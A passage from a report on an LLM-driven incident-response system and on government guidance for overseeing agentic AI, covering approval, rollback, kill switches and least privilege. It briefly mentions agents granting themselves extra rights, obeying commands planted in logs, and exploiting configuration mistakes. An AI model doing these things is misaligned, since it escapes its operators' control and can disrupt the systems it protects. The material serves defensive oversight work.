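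An append-only ledger records the evidence, the policy version and each approval. If the system becomes unstable, an administrator can use a kill switch to return it to basic logging in less than a minute.

#### What the tests covered

Vallabhaneni and colleagues tested how quickly the system loaded data, raised alerts and recommended responses, and how accurately it detected attacks. They used 58 days of records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which include attacks staged by a friendly team. On eight days of data not used in training, 91% of the events the policy flagged were real attacks, and it found 87% of the attacks.

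The system took a median of 6.33 seconds over 100 trials to go from first warning to recommendation, including 3.78 seconds for the LLM to write its explanation. The listed stages add up to 6.33 seconds without any time for a person, although the paper's summary describes this as a complete cycle that includes human approval. If a reviewer took five minutes to read the recommendation, that would be nearly all of the total response time.

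None of these tests covered the reversal scripts, the copy of the network or the kill switch. The policy learned only to make four kinds of query and give a verdict, so its accuracy is no evidence that it would choose the right containment. Vallabhaneni and colleagues mention a penalty for disrupting the business, but the training reward they describe depends only on whether the verdict is correct.

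The figure of 91% is an average for one set of data, so the certainty of an individual alert may be much lower, even below the 71% threshold for the irreversible action. The share of flagged events that are real attacks would also be lower in a network with fewer attacks. The invoice thief might not trigger an alert at all, because one sign-in from outside is far below the limit of 25.

### What governments advise

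*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026) makes system designers and operators, not the agent, responsible for deciding when an action needs human approval. The guidance is for organisations that design, deploy or operate LLM agents. CISA, the US agency for cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, announced it on 1 May 2026 with five other agencies, from the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand (CISA, 2026).

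Shadow AI Watch quotes CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, as wanting AI adoption to align with President Trump's March 2026 Cyber Strategy for America. His statement contains no rule for companies about an agent's rights, rollback or approval.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026), from the US standards institute NIST and the US agencies NSA and CISA, covers only incidents in which an AI agent exceeds its limits through an action that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take. Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but they may also apply to companies that use such agents. They could therefore cover a response agent that gave itself extra rights to finish a repair, but not one that obeyed a command planted in a log.

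NIST, NSA and CISA recommend giving an agent only the access its task requires and, where possible, a strict list of permitted network connections. They warn developers to expect agents to find and exploit configuration mistakes frequently, which is a good reason to test the broker's limits by trying to get around them. The agencies advise using both people and AI systems for such tests, provided the AI cannot harm critical systems.

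For rollback, they say organisations should prepare clean recovery baselines and strengthen containment before an agent resumes work. They also recommend a written control policy that software enforces automatically, and ways to block or terminate an agent quickly. None of their ten technical controls requires a person to approve individual actions.

CISA published *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) after responding to numerous cases in which intruders used LLM-driven tools such as ARTEX and HexStrike against federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure. Like the attacks that Britain's NCSC described, these used familiar methods at greater speed.

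CISA recommends minimum permissions and a separate, protected store for logs, but gives no advice on rollback. For containment, it wants organisations to designate authorised users to carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions". Organisations would then make the difficult decision before an attack, as Kott recommends, but a person would still carry it out. A company could give its response agent the same list of actions once the agent had passed the same tests, though CISA does not propose this.
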